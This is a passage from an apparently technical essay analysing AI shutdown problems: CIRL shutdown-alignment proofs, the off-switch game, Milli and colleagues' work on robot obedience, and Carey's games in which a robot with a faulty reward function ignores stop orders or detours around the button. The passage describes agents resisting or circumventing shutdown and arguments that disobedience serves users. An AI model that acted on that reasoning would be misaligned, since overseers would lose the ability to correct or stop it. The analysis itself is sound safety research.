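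The proof needs the converse of that implication, so the step does not hold as printed. The implication makes the vigilant human's requests at least as frequent as the actual human's, so the vigilant human might still ask in a situation where the actual human never does. The converse is that the actual human asks whenever the vigilant one would, but this amounts to saying that the actual human is vigilant, which is not among the four conditions.

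A small example shows the failure. Suppose a conversation is worth +1 to the user one time in three and −1 otherwise, and nobody can tell in advance which it will be. The bot always continues. The user never asks it to stop, so Condition 3 holds. The conversation is worth −1/3 on average, so a vigilant human would ask for a shutdown every time, including the one time in three when continuing turns out better. The proof requires a probability that is zero, but in this example it is one. The bot's policy isn't optimal, but the proof hasn't used optimality yet.

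The next step of the proof also has a problem. From the claim that going on is never better, the proof concludes that going on is certainly *worse*, $P(U < U_{D_2=0} \mid H_{g^H} = 0) = 1$, and therefore that the optimal agent stops. But U is the utility under the policy the agent actually follows. If that policy stops, U and $U_{D_2=0}$ are equal, so the formula can't be true of an agent that stops. Carey and Everitt make much the same observation in proving a different result, noting that the two expected utilities are equal when shutdown is certain. If the formula did hold, the agent's policy would not be optimal, so the situation the proof is meant to cover can't arise for a CIRL agent.

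### A shorter argument

That suggests a more direct argument, which is not in Carey and Everitt's paper and doesn't use the hypothetical human. It needs two assumptions. The first is that a decision to stop has the same value for the human as an actual shutdown, whatever the agent has observed. This is true if the decision always causes a shutdown and affects her in no other way. The second is that the agent's observations determine what the human observes.

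Let o be any set of observations that the agent may have when it makes its second decision. An optimal policy must do at least as well at o as deciding to stop would. Otherwise the agent could change its decision at o, leave the rest of the policy alone and raise the human's expected utility, and then the policy wouldn't have been optimal. So

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U \mid o] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{D_2=0} \mid o] \;=\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0} \mid o]$$

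where the equality comes from the assumption about stopping. What the human observes may fit several different values of o, since the agent may know things that she doesn't. Her expected utility given her own observations is then an average over those values:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U \mid pa^H] = \sum_o P^{\pi}(o \mid pa^H)\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U \mid o] \;\geq\; \sum_o P^{\pi}(o \mid pa^H)\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0} \mid o] = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U_{S=0} \mid pa^H]$$

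The averaging is valid because o determines $pa^H$. If it didn't, the human's observations could contain more information about U, and the expected utility at o would no longer be the right quantity to average.

So an optimal policy is never worse for the human than stopping, in any situation she can distinguish, which is all that shutdown alignment requires. A shutdown would be required only if the policy were worse for her than stopping, and that never happens. The agent may still shut down often. For example, the optimal chat-bot stops for half of its users, and because it does, stopping is never an improvement on its policy.

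#### Knowing her values and her observations

Condition 1 covers L and condition 4 covers everything else, so together they supply the assumption about observations. The argument also shows that the agent needs to know L because the human normally knows something about her own values that the agent would otherwise miss.

Suppose instead that neither the users nor the bot can tell whether a conversation is good for a particular user, but it is good for 60% of them. An optimal bot continues with everyone, because continuing is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. It is shutdown aligned even though it harms 40% of its users, because none of those users observes anything that favours stopping. Shutdown alignment protects people only from harms they could have anticipated from what they observe.

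#### Control that exists only on paper

The argument needs a stronger condition than the formula for condition 2, $P^{\pi}(S = D_2) = 1$. The formula requires the outcome to match the agent's decision only under the policy the agent actually follows. If the agent never decides to stop under that policy, the formula does not constrain what would happen if it did.

Suppose the chat-bot's stop function works only for users who like the conversation, so that $s = \max(o, 1 - l)$. The bot doesn't manipulate anyone and always decides to go on. Its decision always matches the outcome, so condition 2 holds as printed. The other three conditions hold too. The policy is optimal, with an expected utility of 0, because the bot can't stop for users who dislike the conversation and does the best thing for the rest. But it is not shutdown aligned, because the bot never shuts down for users who dislike the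 conversation, and they get −1 instead of the 0 they would get from a shutdown.

Proposition 18 is therefore false when read literally. The phrase accompanying the formula, "CIRL can control shutdown", suggests that Carey and Everitt meant the stronger condition that a decision to stop *would* cause a shutdown in any situation the agent might face. The proposition holds under that reading, provided that the decision has no other effect on the human.

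#### What is left for condition 3

The shorter argument doesn't use condition 3, and the chat-bot example confirms that alignment doesn't need it. The "manipulate and invert" policy is shutdown aligned even though every user for whom continuing is better makes a needless shutdown request, which violates condition 3 as badly as possible.

Condition 3 helps secure obedience. Suppose it holds, and an optimal agent sees a request to stop but continues. Continuing is never better there than stopping, by condition 3, and it can't be worse on average, because the policy is optimal. So the two must be equal in value. Apart from such ties, the agent obeys every request the human actually makes. If it is also cautious, it is weakly shutdown instructable. Carey and Everitt reach this conclusion in Theorem 10 by way of uncertainty about the human's values.

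This makes condition 3 more useful than its place in the proof suggests, but it also means that the condition assumes more than that the human doesn't press buttons for no reason. Its formula depends on the policy π, so it also restricts the agent, which can manipulate her into making needless requests. Condition 3 therefore partly assumes the good behaviour that we would want a theorem about shutdown to prove.

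### Losing alignment one condition at a time

For each of the other three conditions, a small change to the chat-bot makes only that condition fail, and the bot is then no longer shutdown-aligned. The bot does not manipulate users in any of the three variants, because it would gain nothing by doing so.

To remove the bot's knowledge of the user's values, suppose that users are too polite. Half of them still dislike the conversation, but a user who dislikes it asks the bot to stop only if a fair coin e comes up 0:

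$$h = \max(l, e), \qquad s = o, \qquad u = s(2l - 1)$$

When a user asks the bot to stop, it knows that she dislikes the conversation, and it stops. When she doesn't ask, the probability that she likes the conversation is 2/3, because users who like it are silent twice as often as users who dislike it. Continuing then has an expected value of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, so the optimal bot continues. A user who dislikes the conversation gets −1/2 on average, whereas a shutdown would give her 0. The bot shuts down for her only half the time because it has too little evidence, even though it uses that evidence perfectly.

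Control of shutdown fails if a leftover process keeps the chat window open one time in ten. Let e now be 1 with probability 1/10 and 0 otherwise:

$$h = l, \qquad s = \max(o, e), \qquad u = s(2l - 1)$$

The bot learns each user's values from her request and decides to stop whenever it should. But shutdown is then only 90% likely, so a user who dislikes the conversation still gets −1/10 on average, and alignment requires her shutdown to be certain. No policy for the second decision would be aligned here, because no decision closes the window every time. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) describes a more worrying failure of control, in which an AI system might copy itself and keep influencing its environment after a shutdown.

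For the last variant, suppose that every user likes the conversation and the bot knows it. One time in four, though, a colleague is reading over the user's shoulder ($w = 1$), and then going on is worth −1 to her. She can see the colleague and the bot can't. She is embarrassed to react, so she asks the bot to stop only if a fair coin e comes up 1:

$$h = 1 - we, \qquad s = o, \qquad u = s(1 - 2w)$$

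If she says nothing, the bot puts the chance that a colleague is in the room at 1/7 and goes on, which it expects to be worth 6/7 − 1/7 = 5/7. When there is a colleague, the bot shuts down only half the time, so she gets −1/2 on average. The bot knows what she values, but not whether a colleague is there.

In this last variant, the user could solve the problem by asking the bot to stop every time she saw a colleague. Her request would then give the bot all the information it needs. Condition 4 would still fail as written, because the bot itself would not observe the colleague, but the policy would be aligned. The condition is therefore sufficient for the theorem but not always necessary, and alignment depends heavily on how well people's requests convey what they know.

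### The assumption that the list omits

This analysis assumes that the agent has the right model. CIRL, as Carey and Everitt define it, takes the shutdown problem M as input and maximises expected utility in M. The definition of shutdown alignment also uses the probabilities in M, so M represents both the agent's beliefs and the truth. This setup guarantees that the agent's prior is accurate and its model of the human is realistic, so the four conditions don't include these requirements.

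Carey's thesis distinguishes between an agent's beliefs and reality in another context. It uses a causal model of the agent's beliefs to say what the agent *intends*, and a model of reality to say what the agent has an *incentive* to control. If we apply the same distinction to Proposition 18, the shorter argument still shows that the agent's policy is never worse than stopping according to the agent's own probabilities, but it doesn't show how the policy actually compares with stopping.

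For example, suppose the original chat-bot's programmers estimated its prior from a trial with enthusiasts, so it starts out 99.9% sure that any user likes the conversation. In reality, half of its users dislike the conversation, and they ask it to stop exactly when they dislike it. The programmers also told the bot that users make the wrong request 1% of the time. When a user asks it to stop, the bot estimates the chance that she likes the conversation and asked by mistake as 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.00999, and the chance that she dislikes it and meant the request as 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099. The bot is therefore about 91% sure that she likes the conversation, and it continues.

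This bot ignores every request to stop, although every request is right. It fails only because it reasons from the wrong numbers. The real situation meets all four conditions: the user's request reveals her values to anyone with a correct model, the bot's decision determines whether the conversation continues, she makes no needless requests, and her request reveals everything relevant that she observes.

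The word "knows" in condition 1 obscures this risk. An agent knows someone's values only if it is both certain and correct about them, but it can check only its certainty from its own probabilities. A bot whose programmers had ruled out any dislike of the conversation would conclude that condition 1 held for every user. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post about how far the off-switch result can be relied on, prompted a discussion of agents that are certain but wrong. One participant said that an agent that has learned everything it can may have no uncertainty left, and then it has no reason to defer. That may be fine if it has learned a person's preferences perfectly, but not if its model was wrong from the start.

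Errors in the agent's model of the human can be just as damaging as errors in its prior. Carey and Everitt give an example in which an operator has one of three preferences and reports it to an agent that stands to gain by manipulating her. Manipulation shifts her report, and two possible models of her differ only in how it shifts. If a CIRL agent thinks one model is more likely, it manipulates her, then reverses the shift it expects in order to recover her real preference. If the other model is true, the agent arrives at the wrong preference for every operator and does no better for her than shutting down would. An agent that leaves her alone and does as she asks gets an expected utility of 2/3 under either model.

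Carey knew about this omission, since he had already written a paper on the problem. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), he accepted that an agent that learns values has an incentive to follow shutdown instructions if they give it information about which actions are valuable. He then constructed scenarios in which a programmer's errors in the agent's reward function remove that incentive, and argued for designs that would follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions. Proposition 18 doesn't answer this objection because it doesn't cover agents whose models are wrong. This is a serious limitation, since programmer mistakes are one of the main reasons to want an off switch.

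The table sets each assumption beside a realistic way for it to fail. Condition 2 appears in the stronger form that the proposition needs.

| Assumption | Realistic failure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent knows the human's values | People act out of politeness, habit or confusion, so the same behaviour fits different values | The agent goes on with someone who would be better off if it stopped |
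| 2. A decision to stop would bring about shutdown in every situation | The agent has copied itself or handed its work to other systems | The agent decides to stop and the harm continues |
| 3. The human makes no needless requests | People ask for a shutdown by mistake, or because the agent has manipulated them | Alignment can survive, but the agent may disobey |
| 4. The agent knows what the human observes | She can see a danger that the agent's sensors miss, and her request doesn't fully convey it | The agent reads her values correctly and misjudges the situation |
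| Not listed: the agent's model is correct | Programmers choose a bad prior, a wrong reward function or an unrealistic picture of human behaviour | The agent can ignore justified requests while its own calculations favour going on |

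## Human error and the case for disobedience

People sometimes ask for things that are bad for them by their own standards, and a machine may then serve them better by disobeying. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Smitha Milli and three of CIRL's designers, including Hadfield-Menell, proved that when a person isn't perfectly rational, a robot that infers her preferences and acts on them can do better for her than one that follows her orders. In one of their examples, a self-driving car should let its owner take over if she thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child turn on manual driving by accident.

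Carey and Everitt's condition 3 assumes that the human never asks for a shutdown she doesn't need, which rules out part of this problem. The off-switch game shows how important that assumption is.

### How much error deference can survive

With a rational human, waiting is never worse than acting. Suppose instead that she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. The action is worth +v with probability p and −v otherwise, so acting at once is worth (2p − 1)v. If the robot waits, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

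$$p(1-e)v - (1-p)e\,v = (p-e)v$$

Waiting is at least as good as acting only if e ≤ 1 − p, and at least as good as switching off only if e ≤ p. Neither condition depends on the stakes v. Since 1 − p is the chance that the robot is wrong if it acts, the robot defers only to someone who makes mistakes no more often than it would by acting. The table sets v = 1.

| Probability that the action is good | Acting | Waiting, e = 0.5% | Waiting, e = 2% | Waiting, e = 20% |
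|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.595 | 0.58 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.895 | 0.88 | 0.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.985 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

A robot that is 60% sure its action is good defers even to a person who is wrong one time in five, but a robot that is 99% sure stops deferring once the person's error rate passes 1%.

An agent can be right to ignore a shutdown command. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. There is little doubt about what the car should do, and the toddler has little idea when to stop it, so it would be irresponsible to show the child "a big red off switch". They add that the argument clearly doesn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, because it depends on the toddler's limited reasoning.

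They also considered a human whose errors depend on the stakes. A *noisily rational* human lets the action go ahead with probability $1/(1 + e^{-U_a/\beta})$, where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms and β measures how noisy she is. At β = 0 she is rational, and as β grows she approaches a coin toss. With β = 2, she wrongly stops an action worth 10 less than 1% of the time, but wrongly stops an action worth 1 about 38% of the time. If the robot's belief about $U_a$ follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

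$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot{\pi}^H] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\dot{\pi}^H$ is the rate at which her chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The last term is what the robot would expect to lose if the switch went off at random. The other term is what it gains because her decisions track the action's value. If μ is 0, the robot has no best guess for her to overrule, and waiting is optimal however noisy her decisions are.

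### False alarms and missed dangers

Bell curves and this pattern of error are convenient but unnecessary assumptions. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) worked out the robot's best choice for any belief and any pattern of error. They treat an error-prone human as a perfectly rational player who sometimes has the opposite utility function, so the game contains a conflict even though the robot wants what is good for the human.

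Five numbers settle the robot's choice: the probability p that the action is good, its average gain g when good, its average loss l when bad, and the probabilities that she stops a good action (f, for false alarm) and a bad one (c, for catch). In this notation, acting beats waiting exactly when

$$p\,f\,g > (1-p)\,c\,l$$

The left side is the value she destroys by stopping good actions, and the right side is the harm she prevents by stopping bad ones. The formula explains why Neth's hotel example was so sensitive to error. Alice's average gain from a good booking was nine times her average loss from a bad one, so a small rate of false alarms destroyed more value than her answers could save by preventing bad bookings.

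In the off-switch game, condition 3 is that f = 0. The left side is then zero, so acting is never better than waiting, whatever the robot's prior and however many bad actions the human allows. If she allows too many, the robot may switch itself off, but it has no reason to bypass her.

Suppose a robot is 99% sure that its action is good. A good action is worth 1, a bad one −1, and a stopped one 0. Acting immediately is therefore worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If the human never stops a good action but catches only half of the bad ones, waiting for her decision is worth 0.99 − 0.005 = 0.985, so the robot waits and she keeps control. If she catches every bad action but also stops 2% of the good ones, waiting is worth only 0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 0.97, so the robot acts without giving her the chance to stop it.

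This is a problem for a theory of shutdown because a vigilant human who can't tell whether the agent is safe may have to raise false alarms, and the more often she does, the less reason a CIRL agent has to obey her. High stakes partly offset this. If a bad action does 20 times as much harm as a good one does good, the robot in this example tolerates false alarms up to about 20%, as long as she catches every bad action.

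### Orders as evidence about preferences

The off-switch game has only one decision, so the robot can't learn from experience how to interpret the human's requests. Milli and colleagues studied a setting in which it can. Their model, the *supervision POMDP*, is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step without seeing everything relevant. At each step, the human orders an action, and the robot sees the order and then chooses whether to follow it or act differently. As in CIRL, the two share a reward whose parameters θ only the human knows.

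Most of the results concern a simpler version in which the robot's action doesn't affect what comes next. Each action has a list of features, such as the price and speed of a taxi ride, and the reward is the sum of these features weighted by θ. A *blindly obedient* robot always carries out the order. An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) robot estimates θ from all the orders so far and takes the best action under its estimate.

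Two quantities measure the difference. *Obedience* is the probability that the robot's action matches the order. This section calls it the "obedience rate", because Carey and Everitt use "obedience" for the certainty that an agent will shut down on request. The *autonomy advantage* is the expected reward of the robot's action minus that of the ordered action. It is always zero for an obedient robot, because the robot takes the ordered action.

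In an invented example, a woman always prefers either coffee or tea, but orders the wrong drink one morning in five. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and the IRL robot starts with no idea which she prefers. If she orders coffee twice and then tea, the odds are 4 to 1 that she prefers coffee, so the robot brings coffee on the third morning despite her order. An obedient robot brings the right drink 80% of the time. By the third morning, the IRL robot brings it 89.6% of the time, which is the probability that at least two of three orders are right. Its autonomy advantage, the difference between the two robots' average rewards that morning, is 0.096.

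### The four theorems

Theorem 1 shows that the optimal robot is an IRL robot that uses the posterior mean of θ, and that its autonomy advantage is not negative in any round. The reward is a weighted sum with weights θ, so an action's expected reward equals its reward at the mean weights. Following orders is one of the robot's available policies, so the best policy can't do worse. The advantage is zero in every round only if the best policy is to follow orders.

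By Theorem 2, if an IRL robot's estimate converges on the true θ, its autonomy advantage converges on the largest possible value, and its obedience rate converges on the probability that an order is optimal. In the coffee example, the robot eventually ignores every mistaken order and obeys the rest, so it brings the right drink every time, with an advantage of 0.2 and an obedience rate of 80%.

The robot can gain more by disobeying a woman who makes worse decisions, but the gain takes longer to appear because her orders are weaker evidence of what she wants. If she orders the wrong drink 40% of the time, the advantage of disobeying eventually reaches 0.4, but it is only 0.048 on the third morning.

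The central result, Theorem 3, is that the optimal robot is blindly obedient if and only if the human is rational. If she is rational, the robot can discard every θ under which any of her orders would have been a mistake. Her latest order is then best under every θ that remains, so it is also best on average. For the other direction, suppose obedience is always optimal. The advantage is then always zero. Since it also converges to the largest possible advantage, that must be zero too, so her orders leave nothing to improve. This direction requires the robot's prior to give some weight to the true θ.

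In the one-decision game, a robot that is 90% sure of its action defers to anyone with an error rate below 10%. The theorem's result is worse for shutdown, because if the human's error rate stays fixed while the robot keeps learning, the robot's error rate can fall below hers, and it then stops deferring.

Theorem 4 concerns the first order, when the robot knows least and wrongful disobedience would be hardest to excuse. It compares three ways of estimating θ. The *maximum likelihood estimate* is the θ that makes the orders most probable, ignoring the prior. The others are the posterior mean, which the optimal robot uses, and the most probable θ under the posterior. With a noisily rational human, a robot that uses maximum likelihood follows the first order whenever some θ would make that order the best choice. This result requires a cap on the size of θ, because larger weights always make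 the order look more probable. If any IRL robot would follow the first order, this one does too. The other two estimates offer no such guarantee, since a strong enough prior can outweigh the order.

An IRL robot disobeys an order unless it is best under at least one θ. Milli and colleagues give an example with three actions, whose features are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Whatever the weights, one of the outer actions is at least as good as the middle one, so an order to take the middle one looks like a mistake. They don't discuss shutdown here, but a shutdown that scores zero on every feature would be a middle action, and a robot with this model would treat every request to stop as an error.

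### Simulations with right and wrong models

In their simulations, Milli and colleagues gave the robot 10 actions with 10 features each, drew the features and weights at random from normal distributions, and set β = 2. By a rough calculation, a human this noisy gives the best order only about half the time. The robot estimated the weights by maximum likelihood. As the theorems predict, it earned more reward than an obedient robot and its advantage rose towards the maximum, while its obedience rate fell until it followed only the optimal orders.

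Milli and colleagues then gave the robot faulty models. When the model lacked some of the features the human cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have, and its advantage over a blindly obedient robot could turn negative, which they call "rebellion regret". When the model included features the human didn't care about, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, and its advantage still reached the maximum. They conclude that designers should err towards models that are too complex.

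The taxi rides show why. A robot that tracks only price and speed can't explain why a passenger keeps ordering a slow, expensive route that avoids a bridge she is afraid of, so it treats her orders as noise and takes the bridge. A robot that also tracks the colour of the car has more ways to explain her orders, so it overrules fewer of them.

A wrong value for β doesn't change what the maximum likelihood robot does (Theorem 5). The robot can infer only the ratio of θ to β from the orders, so a wrong β scales all its estimated weights by the same factor and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The optimal robot, whose policy is best when its model is correct, is less robust to a wrong β because it weighs the orders against its prior. Suppose this robot starts out 90% sure that the woman prefers coffee, and she orders tea. If it believes that she errs 5% of the time, the odds are 19 to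 9 in favour of tea and it obeys, but if it believes that she errs 20% of the time, they are 9 to 4 in favour of coffee and it disobeys.

### Testing for missing features

One remedy is to mix the robot's policy with blind obedience. The robot either obeys blindly with a probability that falls to zero over time, or obeys every order for a fixed initial period. In both cases, it still eventually reaches the maximum advantage if its model is right.

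Milli and colleagues also used the initial period to test the model. The robot obeys the first ten orders and, for each one, works out whether it would have followed that order if it had seen no others. By Theorem 4, a maximum likelihood robot with the right features would have followed nearly all of them, as long as the human seldom gives an order that no θ could justify. If the share it would have followed is well below one, the robot probably lacks some features, and it keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise, it starts to act on its own estimate of θ. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing and just as well when none were.

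The test works by finding orders that no set of weights could explain, so it needs choices with many options. If the robot has only two options and their features differ, either choice fits some set of weights. A robot that receives only requests to go on or stop would therefore pass the test whatever features it lacked. The test could also miss considerations that don't come up in the first ten orders, and these are likely to include the reasons for an emergency shutdown.

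### Longer games and costly questions

Researchers have since relaxed other assumptions of the off-switch game. One version runs for many rounds, in which the robot can propose different actions or do nothing. Suppose there are 100 rounds and the human responds to the robot's first proposal by telling it to switch off. The robot learns that this action is bad, but it thinks another action has an even chance of being worth 1 per round. If it ignores the request and proposes the other action, it can expect 0.5 × 99 = 49.5, while switching off is worth 0. The optimal robot therefore stays on, even though the human is rational.

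In this version, the human has only one way to say both "not that" and "stop altogether". Letting her also tell the robot to wait is a small change that restores obedience. A rational human will then ask for a shutdown only when nothing else the robot might propose is worth having, so the robot has no reason to stay on.

Longer games also make human error more likely, because a plan with many steps is harder to judge than a single action. The robot could ask about one small step at a time, but small steps aren't always easy to judge either. For example, someone who approves a program's network traffic one bit at a time can't tell what the bits will do when they arrive.

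Frequent questions also take up the human's time. If answering each one takes time worth k, the robot should ask only when (1 − p − e)v is at least k. For example, suppose the robot is 95% sure of a plan (p = 0.95) with stakes of 10 (v = 10), the human misjudges such plans 1% of the time (e = 0.01), and k is 0.1. Asking gains 0.4, which is more than k, so the robot should ask. If the robot divides the plan into 100 steps with stakes of 0.1 each, asking about a step gains only 0.005, even if the human never misjudges one. The robot then acts without asking, although it might still stop if she told it to.

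Some of these failures are mild. The robot that stays on in the 100-round game, like the one Shah described, doesn't carry out the action that the human rejected. A robot that is 99% sure and attributes her request to error is more dangerous, because it carries out the action she tried to stop.

### Refusing to act and refusing to stop

Writers who see disobedience as good service often point to guide dogs, which refuse to lead their handlers into traffic. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models this as a game between a leader, who proposes actions, and a follower, who obeys or disobeys. The leader can tell which actions reach her goal, but only the follower can tell which are harmful. The follower earns 1 for blocking a harmful action and loses 1 for blocking a harmless one. Optimal play reaches the goal whenever there is a safe path to it.

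The follower's incentives differ slightly from the leader's, however. The follower may prefer a "safety trap", a set of states where it earns a reward each time it blocks a harmful proposal but from which the leader can never reach her goal. She can avoid the trap by insisting on actions that lead to the goal, if any exist. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that a real AI system makes mistakes, and that a faulty follower could obey a harmful order.

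In the guide dog game, a dog that disobeys stands still and leaves everything as it was, so if it is wrong, its handler only loses some time. A robot that refuses to shut down keeps acting over someone's objection, and if it is wrong, the harm continues and that person can no longer stop it. The guide dog example therefore does little to justify refusing a shutdown. The car carrying a toddler is a better example because its passenger is plainly unfit to decide.

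But the toddler's case doesn't require a robot that judges each request on its merits. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that a machine should sometimes refuse, but must give its reasons and often let the user make the final decision. They would let her override a refusal meant to protect her, or one based on law or ethics, if she shows that she has the authority and accepts liability, but not a refusal that protects other people nearby. A toddler has no such authority. Restricting the switch to competent adults would prevent many needless requests without giving the robot any discretion to refuse those adults.

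The IRL robot of Milli and colleagues has no override. If the woman repeats an order, the robot treats it as only a little more evidence. After 100 mornings with 80 orders for coffee and 20 for tea, she would have to order tea 60 times in a row before it brought her any. That is reasonable if, as the robot assumes, her taste never changes and her mistakes are independent of each other, but it would be intolerable in a machine that she was trying to switch off.

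Carey and Everitt take the opposite view, that disobedience removes the safeguard. Their definition of obedience allows no exceptions, because any exception leaves possible situations in which the human comes to harm through lack of control. They do accept limits on a user's control when she makes harmful requests. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) favours selective disobedience as a way to keep a system aligned while it is in use, but treats HAL 9000, the fictional computer that overrides its crew and endangers them, as a warning of how this can go wrong.

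Suppose an overseer stops every bad action and, to be safe, 5% of the good ones. If the robot is 99% sure its action is good, and that confidence is justified, overruling her gains about 0.04v. If the robot is just as sure but the action has only an even chance of being good, overruling her loses 0.475v. A designer who sees more than about an 8% chance of that mistake should build the obedient robot. Milli and colleagues reach a similar practical conclusion, that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey but should err on the side of obedience for now.

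If condition 3 held, the overseer would never stop a good action, so overruling her would gain nothing. When the condition fails, the argument that disobedience serves her well depends on the robot correctly refusing needless shutdown requests. But the robot has to identify those requests using the same model that the off switch is there to correct.

Condition 3 never holds exactly for a noisily rational human, because she has a nonzero probability of giving every possible order. Neither Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nor Milli and colleagues tested how closely real people meet it. Both groups modeled the human with a formula and set the error rates by choosing a value for β.

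## Errors in the agent's model of human values

Carey argued in 2017, in a paper on CIRL published the following year, that a shutdown button is meant for cases in which every other safeguard has failed. If a robot's programmers got its prior and reward function right, as the off-switch theorem assumes, the button is of little use. Carey built a series of small games to test how useful it is when they got something wrong.

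### A reward function with the wrong sign

The games adapt the model of Milli and colleagues, in which the robot knows how reward depends on θ but not the value of θ. In Carey's version, the robot's reward function may also be wrong. The robot receives the correct function with probability 0.9 and one with a sign error with probability 0.1, and it doesn't know that an error is possible. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of whether there is an error. The robot infers θ from the human's orders, assuming that she picks an order at random less than 1% of the time and otherwise gives the best one. For each game, Carey asked whether any way of giving orders would give the human a positive expected reward.

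The first game has no button. The robot chooses between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In the faulty reward function, the risky path is worth 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. Both values are above 1, so a faulty robot takes the risky path whatever the human orders and whatever it learns about θ. In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so she gets −50. These games contribute −2.5 to her expected reward. Even with the best possible orders, her expected reward is only 0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 − 2.5 = −1.05.

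Carey then put a button partway along the risky path, where the human can order a shutdown worth 0. The faulty robot compares 0 with 2 or 54 and carries on, so the button doesn't change her expected reward. Uncertainty about θ is supposed to make the robot defer, but this robot is uncertain only about how good the risky path is. Continuing is better than stopping under both values of θ, so the robot treats her order as one of her rare slips.

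The negative total depends on the numbers Carey chose. If the worst outcome were a loss of less than 29, the game would still be worth playing on average, but the robot would behave the same way at the button. Carey expected similar problems from a wrong prior or a wrong discount rate. Milli and colleagues had proved that the best robot's disobedience never leaves the human worse off on average, but their proof assumes that the robot's posterior is correct. A robot with the wrong formula has the wrong posterior, and further orders don't correct it.

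### A robot that can avoid the button

An obvious remedy is to hard-code the stop, so that the robot shuts down when ordered to, whatever it calculates. Suppose the human orders the safe path, then orders a shutdown if the robot reaches the button anyway. A correct robot takes the safe path and earns 1, while a faulty one ignores the first order, reaches the button and stops, earning 0. Her expected reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. She can raise this to 1.45 if she uses what she knows about θ, ordering the risky path when θ is 0 and pressing the button only when θ is 1. That is 2.5 more than her best result without a working stop, so the stop recovers the whole loss.

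The gain disappears if the robot can get around the button. In the next game, the robot has a third action, which takes it onto the risky path past the point where she can order a shutdown. The faulty robot knows that it would have to obey her at the button, and it believes she could only stop it by mistake. The chance of a mistake is tiny, but the robot takes the detour because doing so doesn't reduce its expected reward. She again loses 50 in 5% of games, and no way of giving orders brings her a positive expected reward.

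By the same arithmetic, a robot with the correct reward function would rather go past the button, because the button would give her a chance to prevent a loss of 50 if she ordered the risky path by mistake when θ was 1. So in this game, only a robot with the wrong reward function has a reason to avoid the button, and that is the robot she needs to stop.

### Paying the robot to stop

Carey next tried using rewards to make the robot shut down. Suppose the programmers add a reward of 100 for shutting down, although a shutdown is worth nothing to the human. They don't know whether their reward function is faulty, so the bonus goes into both the correct and faulty versions. A robot with the faulty version now goes to the button and shuts down. A robot with the correct version does the same, because 100 is more than it can get by being useful, so the human gets 0 in either case.

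Carey also tested a simple version of a subtler approach, utility indifference, in which the reward for shutting down equals whatever the robot expects to earn from the moment it reaches the button. This makes the robot indifferent to stopping once it is there, but gives it no incentive to go there. If a detour around the button lowers its reward by 0.01, the faulty robot goes to the button and lets her stop it. If the detour raises its reward by 0.01, the robot takes the detour and she loses 50. Carey thought that a small gain was just as realistic as a small loss, since a robot might find another use for the materials or computing power that the button takes up.

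One could instead keep the robot exactly indifferent between the two routes, and it would then need a tie-breaking rule. Carey considered having the robot defer to the human whenever it is indifferent. But a robot with this kind of compensation is indifferent every time it could shut down, so it would always defer, and there would be little point in giving it any autonomy.

The table lists the games with a button alongside the requirements that Soares and colleagues set for a utility function. The last four games include the hard-coded stop and the detour.

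| Game | What the faulty robot does when θ = 1 | What the human can expect | Requirement that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to stop | Ignores the order | A loss | Shut down when the button is pressed |
| Hard-coded stop, no detour | Stops | At least 0.9 | None in this game |
| Free detour | Goes around the button | A loss | Have no incentive to prevent a press |
| Reward of 100 for shutting down | Stops, as a correct robot does | 0 | Have no incentive to cause a press |
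| Compensation, detour costs 0.01 | Stops | At least 0.9 | None in this game |
| Compensation, detour earns 0.01 | Goes around the button | A loss | Have no incentive to prevent a press |

Carey also counted the free detour and the profitable one as violations of a fourth requirement, that the agent build only successors that obey. Going around the button is equivalent to removing the parts that would carry out a shutdown, and a robot willing to do that would also build a subagent without those parts. Carey didn't list the fifth requirement, that the agent otherwise pursue its normal task, as violated, but the reward of 100 clearly violates it.

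### A sign error in practice

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a bug of this kind in a real system, a language model trained on people's ratings of its text. A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward, which would usually have produced incoherent text. But the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty term, so the model kept writing natural language while being trained toward the opposite of what the raters wanted. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the training run and discovered the problem only after it had finished. They suggested letting any rater stop a training run, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker halt the production line.

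The raters did their job, but the training process used their ratings to make the model write the worst text it could. Nobody tried to stop the model, so the incident isn't evidence that such systems resist shutdown. The remedy the researchers suggested works outside the reward calculation, as Carey's hard-coded stop does.

### Priors broad enough to contain the truth

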